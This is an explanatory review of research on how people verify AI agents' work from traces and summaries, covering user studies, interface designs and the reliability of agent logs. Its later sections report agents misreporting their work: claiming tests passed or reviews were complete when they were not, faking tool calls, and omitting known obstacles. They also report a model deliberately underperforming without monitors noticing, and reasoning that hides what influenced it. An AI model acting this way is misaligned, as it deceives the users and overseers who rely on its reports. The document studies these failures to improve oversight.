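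- **In unfamiliar territory, trust the agent.** One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given how much there is to read. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to identify the two cities farthest apart among the birthplaces of American presidents.

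Still, a quick check of the result can miss a serious flaw in how the agent got there. In another of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

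An experiment that scored readers on the final answer would count accepting this result as correct, but the same shortcut could easily give a wrong answer with other flies. Fieldwork can uncover this kind of problem because researchers see how people in a particular job decide what counts as good work, but it cannot show how common the problem is. The team's job was also to examine agents, so it probably looked harder than most users would.

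### Silent defects: a study of 36 programmers

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in a coding agent's code so that they could count the ones people missed. Thirty-six participants each completed six short Python tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

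Participants easily identified the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants were usually confident whether or not they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

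| | Silent defect fixed | Silent defect left in |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, first three tasks (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Average confidence, last three tasks (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| How thoroughly they felt they had checked (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Average time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of that time without typing | 62% | 43% |

Confidence barely distinguished the two groups. Participants' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a somewhat better guide. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. But they may partly have been judging by the outcome, since finding a bug is a good reason to feel thorough. The outcome also affects the time difference, because fixing a defect takes time as well as finding it. The pauses in typing are consistent with people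 stopping to read and think, but the researchers could not confirm this.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions performed. The feedback may have made them more careful, or they may just have had more practice. A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this needs a larger study.

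Dissanayake and colleagues attribute many of the misses to generic checks, which did not produce evidence that could reveal the defect. In other cases, participants saw such evidence and misinterpreted it. A small invented example shows the difference between a generic check and a diagnostic one. A shop wants free shipping on orders of $50 or more and a $5 charge on all others, and an agent writes this function:

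```python
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The code uses "more than 50" where the shop asked for "50 or more". A user could check it in several ways:

| Check | Result with correct code | Result with this code | Type of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run without an error? | Yes | Yes | Generic |
| An order of $20 | 5 | 5 | Generic |
| An order of $80 | 0 | 0 | Generic |
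| An order of $50 | 0 | 5 | Diagnostic |

A check is diagnostic for a defect if correct code and defective code give different results. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes this precise:

odds that the code is right after a pass = odds before × P(pass if right) ÷ P(pass if wrong)

For this defect, a test order of $20 is certain to pass whether the code is right or wrong, so the result doesn't change the odds that the code is right. Testing orders of $30, $90 and $200 as well would take longer and feel more thorough, but it would not help. An order of $50 can reveal the defect, and a user can think of testing it by rereading the requirement and noticing the words "or more". Even then, a user who sees the result 5 and has forgotten the exact rule might think it is correct.

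The same distinction applies to web agents. On the aquarium task, redoing the arithmetic is a generic check, because the sum is right even if the agent guessed the youth price. Looking for the youth price on the ticket page is a diagnostic check. The amount of detail in a trace therefore matters less than whether the trace leads the reader to a diagnostic check.

The tasks in this study were short, the participants' median skill level was described as intermediate, and no real customers depended on the code. Professionals working on their own systems might check more carefully, or less carefully if they are busy. The study's strength is that the researchers knew where every defect was, so they could count missed defects that people in an interview would not know to mention.

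### Why adding a reviewer is not enough

The participants in the coding study had the requirements, the code, a way to test it and a warning about the checks, but they still left most of the silent defects in. Passi and Singh argue more broadly that putting a person in charge of an agent does not by itself make the agent safe. The person needs to know what the system can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it and be able to step in in time. The last of these depends on the other three, because being able to pause an agent doesn't help someone who cannot tell when to pause it.

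In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into ways for users to step in and much less into helping users understand what the agent had done. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Passi and Singh warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

They recommend that builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also recommend that organisations using agents give reviewers enough time and training, the authority to stop or repeat a run, and access to the records after an incident. The fruit fly case supports the first recommendation, since the answer alone gave no sign of the shortcut. The recommendations for organisations are sensible but go beyond what observing one laboratory can establish. Passi also co-wrote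 the interview study with developers, so the agreement between the two works is weaker support than agreement between separate teams would be.

The coding study offers some independent evidence that knowledge matters. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. So an organisation choosing someone to check an agent's work should probably look first for a person who could do the work themselves, and expect even that person to miss many errors.

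## Shortening the trace: summaries of the process, the sources or the requirements

Even skilled reviewers have limited time, so designers often shorten the trace before anyone reads it. The information they leave out affects which errors a reader can still find. In the second of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's main actions, a text with citations linking the answer to its sources, and a specification summary listing the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

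### Three summaries of the same run

Suppose that on the aquarium task the agent finds an adult day ticket for $40 but no price for the five-year-old, and guesses $25. The two-year-old gets in free, and passes for the family cost $280. (These prices are invented, as are the sample summaries below.) The agent calculates:

saving = 4 × (2 × $40 + $25) − $280 = $140

If the real youth price is $30, the correct answer is $160.

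In the flowchart, each box is an important action and the arrows show the order:

open the ticket page → collect the ticket prices → open the pass page → collect the pass prices → calculate → $140

A frame around several boxes marks a job that the agent repeated, such as looking up reviews for six hikes. Clicking on an outlined box opens the matching screenshots. The reader can quickly see the agent's route, and would notice if it had never looked for pass prices. But the chart doesn't show how well each action went. The box "collect the ticket prices" would look the same if the agent had found the youth price.

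The citation design is a short text that gives the answer, the reasons for it and a brief account of the process. For this run it might read: "The family would save $140. Day tickets at the Seattle Aquarium cost $105 per visit, or $420 for four visits, and the passes cost $280." Readers can click on underlined names and descriptions of actions to open a screenshot. This works well for the adult price, which came from a web page, but the guess has no source page and is included in the $105 without being mentioned.

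Screenshots avoid a weakness of web links. Zhang and colleagues point out that when an agent has filtered and sorted a page, a link to it may open the page without those settings. On the aquarium's site, a link might open the prices for a different day.

The specification summary has two lists, one of requirements and one of assumptions. Designers can write the requirements as a checklist before the run and tick each one the agent meets. The assumptions are harder to predict because many arise only when the agent has to make a choice during the run.

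| Requirements | Ticked? |
|---|---|
| The adult ticket price comes from the aquarium | Yes |
| The youth ticket price comes from the aquarium | No |
| The passes cover two adults and two children | Yes |
| The calculation covers four visits | Yes |

*Assumptions:* a youth ticket costs about $25; the family lives outside Washington State; every visit is on a day when adults pay $40.

A reader of these lists learns about the guess straight away, but not which pages the agent visited or in what order.

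| Design | What it keeps | What it discards | The guessed youth price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions and their order | Most of what each action found | Hidden inside a normal-looking box |
| Citation | The answer, the reasons and the pages behind them | Most of the order, and failed searches | Part of a total, with no source of its own |
| Specification | Conditions for a correct answer, and the agent's choices | The route the agent took | An unticked requirement and a listed assumption |

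The guess is easiest to see in the specification partly because whoever wrote the lists thought to include it. If a checklist required only "ticket prices for the whole family", that item could be ticked and the guess would be as hidden as it is in the flowchart.

### Twelve people check nine results

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited twelve employees of a large technology firm, eight of whom had taken part in their first study. Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task earlier and were returning to a finished result. They checked three results with each design, two wrong and one right, with designs and tasks in random order. For each result they answered "yes", "no" or "insufficient information to confirm", and wrote down why.

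The tasks came from AssistantBench, and the researchers preferred questions that required more than one screenshot to settle. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o model produced the runs, but the researchers made the summaries by hand, in a Wizard-of-Oz design. They also highlighted the relevant parts of the screenshots in yellow. The full Magentic-UI trace stayed on the right of the screen in all three conditions, so participants could always look up what a summary had left out.

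| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs judged correctly | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Right outputs judged correctly | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| All outputs judged correctly | 57% | 63% | 77% |
| Mean time, all outputs | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |
| Mean time, wrong outputs | 427 seconds | 294 seconds | 542 seconds |
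| Mean time, right outputs | 320 seconds | 574 seconds | 492 seconds |

The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages, which imply that each design is missing one of its 24 planned trials with wrong outputs. Participants detected six more errors with the specification than with the flowchart, and they accepted every correct output. They also took over two minutes longer per task.

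Dividing the total time on wrong outputs by the number of errors found gives about 18 minutes per error with the flowchart, 14 with the specification and 9 with citations. On these figures, the specification is the best choice for a reader who wants to find as many errors as possible, and citations might be better for a reader with little time.

"Detected" slightly overstates the result here. Partway through the study, the researchers realised that "insufficient information" was a reasonable answer to some of the tasks, and the first author decided which ones before the analysis. On those tasks, a participant could get a correct score without knowing what was wrong. That is less than finding the error, but it is still useful in practice because someone who isn't convinced will probably not act on the result.

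### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

When participants accepted a wrong answer, the most noticeable reason they gave was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Six of the twelve said something like this. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another that "I could follow a similar process as it did".

A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can follow sensible steps and still get a fact wrong. On the aquarium task, an agent that guesses the youth price takes almost the same steps as one that finds it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the process looks reasonable in 95% of runs with a right answer and 80% of runs with a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, a reader who first thought the answer was 50% likely to be right should raise that to about 54% after seeing a reasonable process, which is too small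 a change to justify accepting the answer.

A flowchart encourages the mistake because it shows little except the steps. One participant said it was not enough for finding errors "unless there is like a step where the overall assumption is incorrect". Some errors do show in the process. On a task that depended on reviews by parents, another participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewer had a child, and correctly rejected the answer. A missing step like this is easier to see in a list of actions than in a page of screenshots. So a flowchart may be reasonably good for spotting a bad plan but poor for spotting errors in the details of how a good one was carried out.

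Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues infer from the "reasonable process" comments and the flowchart's low score that the flowchart caused this kind of overreliance. That is plausible but not conclusive, because participants could see the full process in every condition and the researchers do not report how many of the comments came from flowchart trials.

Showing evidence can also mislead people. Four participants accepted wrong answers at least partly because the screen showed supporting evidence. One wrote that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others did not open all the screenshots for a claim that had several, or thought they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something. A highlighted screenshot of the adult ticket price is good evidence for that price, but a reader may feel that the youth price is supported too.

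The citation design had two further problems. Three participants found it hard to work out where they were in the process, and one complained that the text could reverse the order of the steps. This person wanted to find the earliest error, because everything after it would be unreliable. Another objected that citations make the reader follow the agent's path, so that "we cannot validate by other sources". Checking that the agent copied a price correctly won't reveal that it chose a poor website. Several participants checked where information came from and worried when the agent had relied on an AI-generated summary or a page title in the search results. A citation to either may look as reliable as one to the aquarium itself.

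### Requirements without their context

The specification had the opposite fault from the flowchart: it listed what to check but gave readers little idea of how the agent had reached its result. One participant said the "context is very torn apart", and another did not know how to fit the separate items into a decision. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with citations, which complicates the argument for short summaries. One said they "mainly had to go check the whole trajectory" themselves.

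The specification may have been incomplete, so that readers had to spend extra time working out what it left out, or it may have worked as intended by giving them something specific to look for, such as the source of the youth price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the lack of context might have made people think harder. If so, some of the improvement in error detection may have come from the extra reading, and a designer who added more context to save time could lose part of that improvement.

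Participants were more positive about the assumptions. Six praised them, and two used them to find errors. A participant who ranked the specification first said that it showed what the agent could not find, while the other designs conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". Showing these gaps is an important advantage on a task like the aquarium one.

However, an unticked box could mean either that the agent had not met a requirement or that it had met it incorrectly, and participants wanted to know which. The family may have to phone the aquarium if it publishes no youth price, but the user can correct the price in seconds if the agent took the wrong one from a page that also lists the right one.

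A ticked box could also be wrong. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, they ticked it. This was realistic, since an automatic system would often have nothing better to go on, but it means that a summary can be false as well as incomplete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think we need to know what is in a summary before asking what readers do with it.

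### What people liked and what they trusted

At the end, participants ranked the three designs and the full Magentic-UI trace, once by overall preference and once by how well each would help them check a result. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

| | Overall preference | Help with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Citation | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Flowchart | 2.75 | 3.25 |
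| Full Magentic-UI trace | 3.00 | 2.00 |

People ranked the full trace last for preference and first for checking, because of its level of detail. They seem to have felt that it contained what they needed. A company that chose a display by asking users which one they liked could therefore end up with one that those users considered worse for finding errors.

Participants disagreed a lot, which is not visible in the averages. On both questions, at least one person ranked each of the four displays first and at least one ranked it last, except that nobody ranked the flowchart first for checking. All twelve participants gave an overall preference. For the second ranking, the published table lists eight people and the text lists three. Eight is more likely, because three people's ranks cannot average 3.25. With eight people, the gap between 2.00 and 2.25 is only two places in total, so the order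 could easily have been reversed.

### How much the comparison can show

The biggest problem with the error detection figures is that each design was tested on different tasks. With only two wrong outputs per design, one design may have had easier errors. Suppose the display had no effect, and readers would find the errors in the flowchart's two wrong outputs 30% and 50% of the time, and those in the specification's two 60% and 70% of the time. The designs would then score 40% and 65%, almost exactly what the study found.

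Gaps this large between tasks are not unusual, as we saw in the study of silent defects in code. With citations, participants spent nearly twice as long on the right output as on the wrong ones, but only one output was right, so something about that task may explain the whole difference.

The researchers could have dealt with this by rotating the tasks, so that four people saw each task as a flowchart, four with citations and four as a specification. Harder tasks would then have counted equally against every design. The researchers did not do this because the study was meant to explore ideas for a later interface, and they say that it was not balanced by task.

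The sample was also very small, with 23 trials per design. If those trials are treated as independent, the 26-point gap between the flowchart and the specification has a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 54 points. This rough interval is too narrow because it ignores the differences between tasks.

Other features of the study make the results harder to apply elsewhere:

- The times include thinking aloud and typing answers. Someone with more to say about an unfamiliar display would appear slower even if they read it just as quickly.
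- Eight of the twelve participants already knew Magentic-UI from the first study. They may have been more willing to open the full trace, and may have ranked it higher, than a new user would.
- The researchers knew which outputs were wrong when they wrote the summaries. They followed the trace, but they may still have been better than an automatic system at choosing which assumptions to list.
- Nobody checked results with the full trace alone, so the study can't show whether any of the summaries was better than no summary.

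The ranking of the three designs is therefore a hypothesis that still needs testing, though it led Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues to base their next interface on the specification, this time linked directly to the trace. The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages because they do not depend on comparing different tasks. They show that some readers accept a wrong answer because the steps look sensible, and that some find a checklist hard to use without an account of what the agent did. Even when the specification appeared next to the full trace, participants failed to reject or question 8 of the 23 wrong outputs.

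Participants generally wanted an overview with details they could open when needed. One suggested showing unverified requirements and the most important assumptions first. Several wanted to combine designs, for example by adding a flowchart to the specification, and four thought the best format would depend on the task.

### Claude Code and "Read 3 files"

The complaints about missing file names in Claude Code were part of a public argument in early 2026 about what a short trace should leave out. The product had begun to combine file reads and searches into single lines, which Anthropic's release notes of 27 January call "collapsed read/search groups". Users now saw a line such as "Read 3 files" instead of the file names.

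Boris Cherny (bcherny), whom Fortune (2026) identifies as the executive who leads Claude Code, defended the change on Hacker News in February. At launch, he wrote, the agent could work for less than 30 seconds before going off track, but now it often ran for minutes, hours or days. He said the output could overwhelm people, especially in a terminal, which has limited space and only one font size. Anthropic's staff had used the condensed view for more than a month before release, and he said most users preferred it, but he admitted that "we missed the mark for a subset of our users".

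One of the critics, a chief technology officer, said that in a large codebase, files containing the word "payment" may belong to unrelated parts of the business, and the agent can easily start in the wrong one. This developer wanted to see the names of the files Claude was reading in the first three seconds, before moving on to another task. Another user asked what anyone was supposed to do with the number of files.

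The file names are a diagnostic check, in the sense used for the shipping function, but the count is not, because "Read 3 files" looks the same whether or not the agent opened the right files. Similarly, "collect the ticket prices" looks the same whether or not the agent found the youth price. The names add a few words, but they may be the most useful words on the screen for someone who knows the codebase.

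The change was even harder on a user who relied on a screen reader. Sighted people can skim a long log, but this user had to listen to it line by line. The condensed view gave too little information, and the detailed view added the agent's thinking and whole files to the audio. The old display, which showed file names and search patterns but little else, had been a usable middle ground. The reworked verbose mode was meant to restore that level of detail, but others in the discussion still found the mode too wordy or lost their place when they switched to it.

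On 17 February, Anthropic changed the condensed view to show the current file or search pattern under the summary line while the agent was working. This helps the developer who wants to check the first three seconds, but is less useful to someone who comes back after the run. Later versions also added shorter views. *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #8*, by the blogger thezvi, lists recaps for people who have stepped away from a session and a focus mode that shows only the final results.

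Neither side measured whether people caught more or fewer errors. Cherny gave no figures for how many users preferred the condensed view, and people who dislike a product change are more likely than others to join a discussion about it. The complaints are useful because they identify details that people had been using to steer the agent, which they would probably not mention if asked only whether the log is too long.

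The decision to hide summaries of the model's thinking led to a second dispute. TechRadar's *AMD AI head slams Anthropic's coding tool after months of frustration* reports an analysis of more than 6,800 coding sessions by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD. She found that Claude Code had got worse at complex tasks around the time the thinking was hidden, and argued that the model needed extended reasoning for them. Cherny answered that the change affected only the display.

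The timing does not establish the cause, because Anthropic changed other things too. On 4 March, Anthropic announced in its release notes that Opus 4.6 would use medium effort by default for some subscribers, which reduces how much the model thinks. One of Laurenzo's measures, a count of cases such as the agent giving up early or asking for unnecessary permission, rose from zero in early March to about ten a day afterwards. That rise fits the change in effort at least as well as it fits the hidden summaries, which date from February. According to thezvi, Anthropic reversed the effort change on 7 April and three days later fixed a separate bug that had been deleting the model's earlier thinking from some sessions. Users who had left the summaries off had one less way to tell whether the model was thinking less or the product was only showing less of its thinking.

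## When the trace misreports or leaves out what the agent did

In one of the nine completed pizza orders in the first Magentic-UI study, the participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found only two items in the cart.

The log was wrong, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. How much to trust a line in a trace depends on its source, but an interface may show recorded events, the model's reasoning and the model's reports on finished work in a single column.

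| Content | What produces it | How it can fail | How a reader can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded events, such as clicks, commands and screenshots | The software that runs the agent | The action has no effect, or affects the wrong thing | Look at the result itself, such as the cart |
| Reasoning text | The model, before or between actions | It leaves out what influenced a choice | Compare it with the actions and the pages |
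| Reports, such as summaries and closing messages | The model, after the actions | It claims more than the agent did or checked | Find the event that would establish each claim |

The wrong count in the pizza order may have come from the software recording three clicks on an "add to cart" button, one of which did nothing, or from the model writing a summary that assumed all three had worked. Either way, opening the cart would have revealed the mistake.

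### What a recorded event establishes

Recorded events are usually the best evidence in a trace because the agent does not compose them. But a recorded click shows only that the agent clicked. Similarly, *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests how well coding agents build other agents, points out that a log entry marked "completed" does not prove that the files ended up in the intended state.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe several real sessions in which the recorded events were genuine and the agent drew the wrong conclusion from them:

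- An agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but for an older version. The new one had not started.
- A plugin passed a startup test in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally. The test had used a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin hung when the user tried it.
- An agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still asked for 100.
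- An agent filtered the output of a code checker so that only the summary line remained, then reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.

A reader can test events like these by checking exactly what each one applies to. For the health check, the reader would compare the version number in the result with that of the fix. The comparison takes seconds, but nothing about a green result prompts a reader to make it.

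The record is also independent only if the agent cannot alter it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* mentions an incident in which agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026).

### Comparing plans and reports with the log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also studied the message an agent writes when it finishes. Their data come from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions span 205 code repositories and 15 model versions. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the sessions, OpenCode for 11%, Codex for 4% and Gemini CLI for 1%.

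They compared three records of each session: the plan the agent stated, the log of its actions and its closing report. Prose and commands are hard to compare directly, so they sorted the contents of all three into six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing. A language model extracted the planned steps and the claims in the reports. Many sessions lacked one of the records, so the sample size varies by measure.

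The first measure is how much of the work the report leaves out:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Across 5,115 sessions, reports omitted an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. Even a completely honest report with four claims would therefore omit 55 of 59 actions, or 93%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that the omission rate partly reflects length, and it may reflect little else.

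They also asked a language model to reconstruct the types of action logged from the report alone. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, but the reports are short, which limits this score too. A sparse report is hardly a warning sign, because omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

The next measure tests whether reports describe the plan instead of the work:

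repair index = share of the report that matches the plan − share of the report that matches the log

Both matches take order into account. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file, then stops, but reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both claims match the plan, but only one matches the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was zero, and 39% of sessions had a positive index. The index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back towards the plan when the work departs from it.

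Part of this rise follows from how the index is calculated. The index can be above zero only when an agent departs from its plan, because if the agent carries out every planned step in order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log. This does not explain why reports usually resembled the plan more than the log when the departures were largest. The drift may well be real, but the correlation probably exaggerates it.

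The claims that they checked by hand are easier to interpret:

| Claim in the report | What the log contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Searches through the test files, but no command that runs them | No |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands that inspect an automated check, but none that creates a pull request (a proposed code change) | No |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, edits, a commit and a push | Yes |

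The repair index would not catch the first claim, because searching the test files and running them both count as "executing". Busy developers would also most like to rely on this kind of claim.

Hand-checking found support for 36% of 99 such claims, while the language model used on the whole data set found support for 67% of the same claims. The two agreed only slightly more often than chance (kappa 0.19). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's overall estimate that 35% of claims were unsupported, though they expect the true figure to be higher. The 99 claims cannot provide a better estimate because they came from the harder cases that simple matching rules could not settle. The study also covers only coding agents, so reports by web agents may be better or worse.

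### How often reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues provide a firmer figure from the same collection of sessions. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records of the work contradicted or did not support, and 100 contained two or more. One author compared the reports with the records, and another verified the results. They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent had run no test, and they left a claim unresolved if the evidence was unavailable.

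Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent overstated its success, for example by calling a job finished when one part was missing. Users had noticed all 339, so the sample probably underrepresents subtle errors.

Some false claims were easy to spot. One agent reported that a project's list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14 after it added four, and the user asked how that could be. But the agent had also written the wrong total into a project file and had to correct that too. In the median case, dealing with a false claim took three more messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of the agent's time.

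Agents' reports seem to be more reliable when they admit a problem. In one part of *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers can trust reports of failure and focus on checking reports of success.

### Whether the reasoning text is faithful

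Like the report, the reasoning text can leave out what influenced the model, even though the model writes it before it acts. To test whether the reasoning is faithful, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Reasoning models are more faithful than other language models, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which they mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models have denied seeing a hint that they were using.

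These experiments mostly use exam-style questions, but similar influences can affect a web agent. It might choose a ticket site because that site came first in the search results, but write only that the site lists the prices. Everything it wrote would be true, but the reader still wouldn't know why it passed over the aquarium's own site.

*Lie to Me* (2026) draws a related distinction between faithfulness and monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. Reasoning that leaves out a key factor can look faithful and still be hard to monitor. A reader can check a false statement against the page, but an omission gives them no statement to check.

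Reasoning text can still help people oversee agents. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring it can reveal misbehaviour far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but warns that this advantage may not survive changes in training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it deliberately performed badly without the monitors noticing.

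OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Someone who asks Astra to compare ticket prices therefore has no particular reason to suspect a cover-up. It is more likely that the trace leaves out a useful remark. Inc. Russia reports that an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that newer models can increasingly solve complex tasks without writing out the intermediate steps. The study attributes this partly to training methods and to efforts to save computing costs. Such a model might estimate a youth price without writing "I could not find it".

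Many users see even less than the model writes. In the SWE-chat data, 11.5% of sessions contained separate thinking text, with a median length of 40 characters. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take this to mean that the products had summarised the thinking.

Reasoning text is therefore most useful for finding problems. If the agent writes that it will estimate a price, the reader knows what to check. If the agent writes that everything is in order, or doesn't mention a problem, the reader still needs to compare the answer with the pages.

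### Why a longer list of actions does not reveal omissions

Some of the most important facts about a run never appear as actions. On the aquarium task, the agent treated the family as non-residents by leaving a box unticked. The software records nothing when the agent leaves a box alone, so a log could list every action in the run and still omit this assumption.

People overlook such defaults too. One AssistantBench task is to compare shipping prices, and the official answer assumes that the parcel is not going to a home. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that a home address would have required ticking a box. Two participants in their third study reasonably suspected that something was missing when a summary listed few or no assumptions.

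Information that the agent looked for and did not find is slightly easier to trace, because the search leaves events in the log. But these events look like ordinary browsing: the agent opened a page, scrolled and went elsewhere. The reader has to go through the whole page to discover that it did not contain the price. A good closing report would mention the failure, but such reports may be getting less common. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI documentation that describes these newer models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra.

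Similarly, the log shows when the agent abandoned a website, but not whether it did so because the site blocked it, the information was missing or another site looked easier. Six of the twelve participants in the comparison of summaries wanted to know when and why the agent had failed to find something. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest summarising the abandoned paths, or having the agent try several paths so that the user can see how much the answers vary.

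A trace contains no events for sources the agent never consulted. Smyth and colleagues measured this with twelve models and five review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security flaws. In each task, the agent had to review a set of files in which the researchers had planted defects. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of 1,140 |
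|---|---|---|
| The agent read something from every file | 366 | 32% |
| It missed at least one file and admitted the gap | 152 | 13% |
| It missed at least one file and did not mention it | 213 | 19% |
| It missed at least one file and claimed a full review | 409 | 36% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate to subagents, the agents covered more files but still failed to disclose the gap in at least 83% of the incomplete reviews. These rates should not be applied to everyday work, because the researchers made the tasks demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

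A full log of one of these runs would list every file the agent opened, but to notice the one it skipped, the reader would have to compare the log with the contents of the folder. Noticing any of the four kinds of omission requires a similar comparison with a list of what the agent should have read, found or decided. Adding more actions to the trace doesn't supply that list.

Software can make the comparison for a folder of files and show "41 of 43 files read". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface could mark planned steps that have no matching action. They also suggest marking claims of success that no recorded check supports, such as "All tests pass" in the session above.

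Checking whether an agent's search was complete is harder on the open web because nobody has a complete list of the relevant sources. In the third Magentic-UI study, every participant felt on at least one task that the agent had not been thorough enough. One participant more or less trusted that the search was complete, and said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

### "Not found" and "contradicted"

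A list of requirements, as in the specification summary, gives the reader something to compare the run with. To remove the ambiguity of an unticked box, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave each requirement in their third study one of three marks: completed, unknown or contradicted. "Unknown" covers information that the agent did not find. The details in this example are invented:

| Requirement | What happened in the run | Mark | What the reader can do |
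|---|---|---|---|
| The adult price comes from the aquarium | The agent used the $40 on the ticket page | Completed | Check the page if the stakes are high |
| The youth price comes from the aquarium | The agent found no price and used $25 | Not found | Look elsewhere, or ask the aquarium |
| The passes cover two adults and two children | The agent priced a pass that covers one adult | Contradicted | Reject the answer and price the right pass |

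A contradicted requirement is a reason to reject the answer, because the page and the answer cannot both be right. A requirement marked "not found" doesn't show whether the answer is right. The guess of $25 might be correct, so rejecting the answer could be a false rejection.

What a reader can conclude from "not found" also depends on how well the agent searched. Suppose an agent looks for 100 prices, 50 of which are online, and finds 30. It marks the other 70 as not found, although 20 of them (29%) are online. If it had found 45, only 5 of the 55 missing prices (9%) would be online. The mark is much more useful if the agent also notes where it looked. A reader who sees "not found on the ticket page" can try the rest of the website, but after "not found anywhere on the aquarium's website" it may make more sense to call the aquarium.

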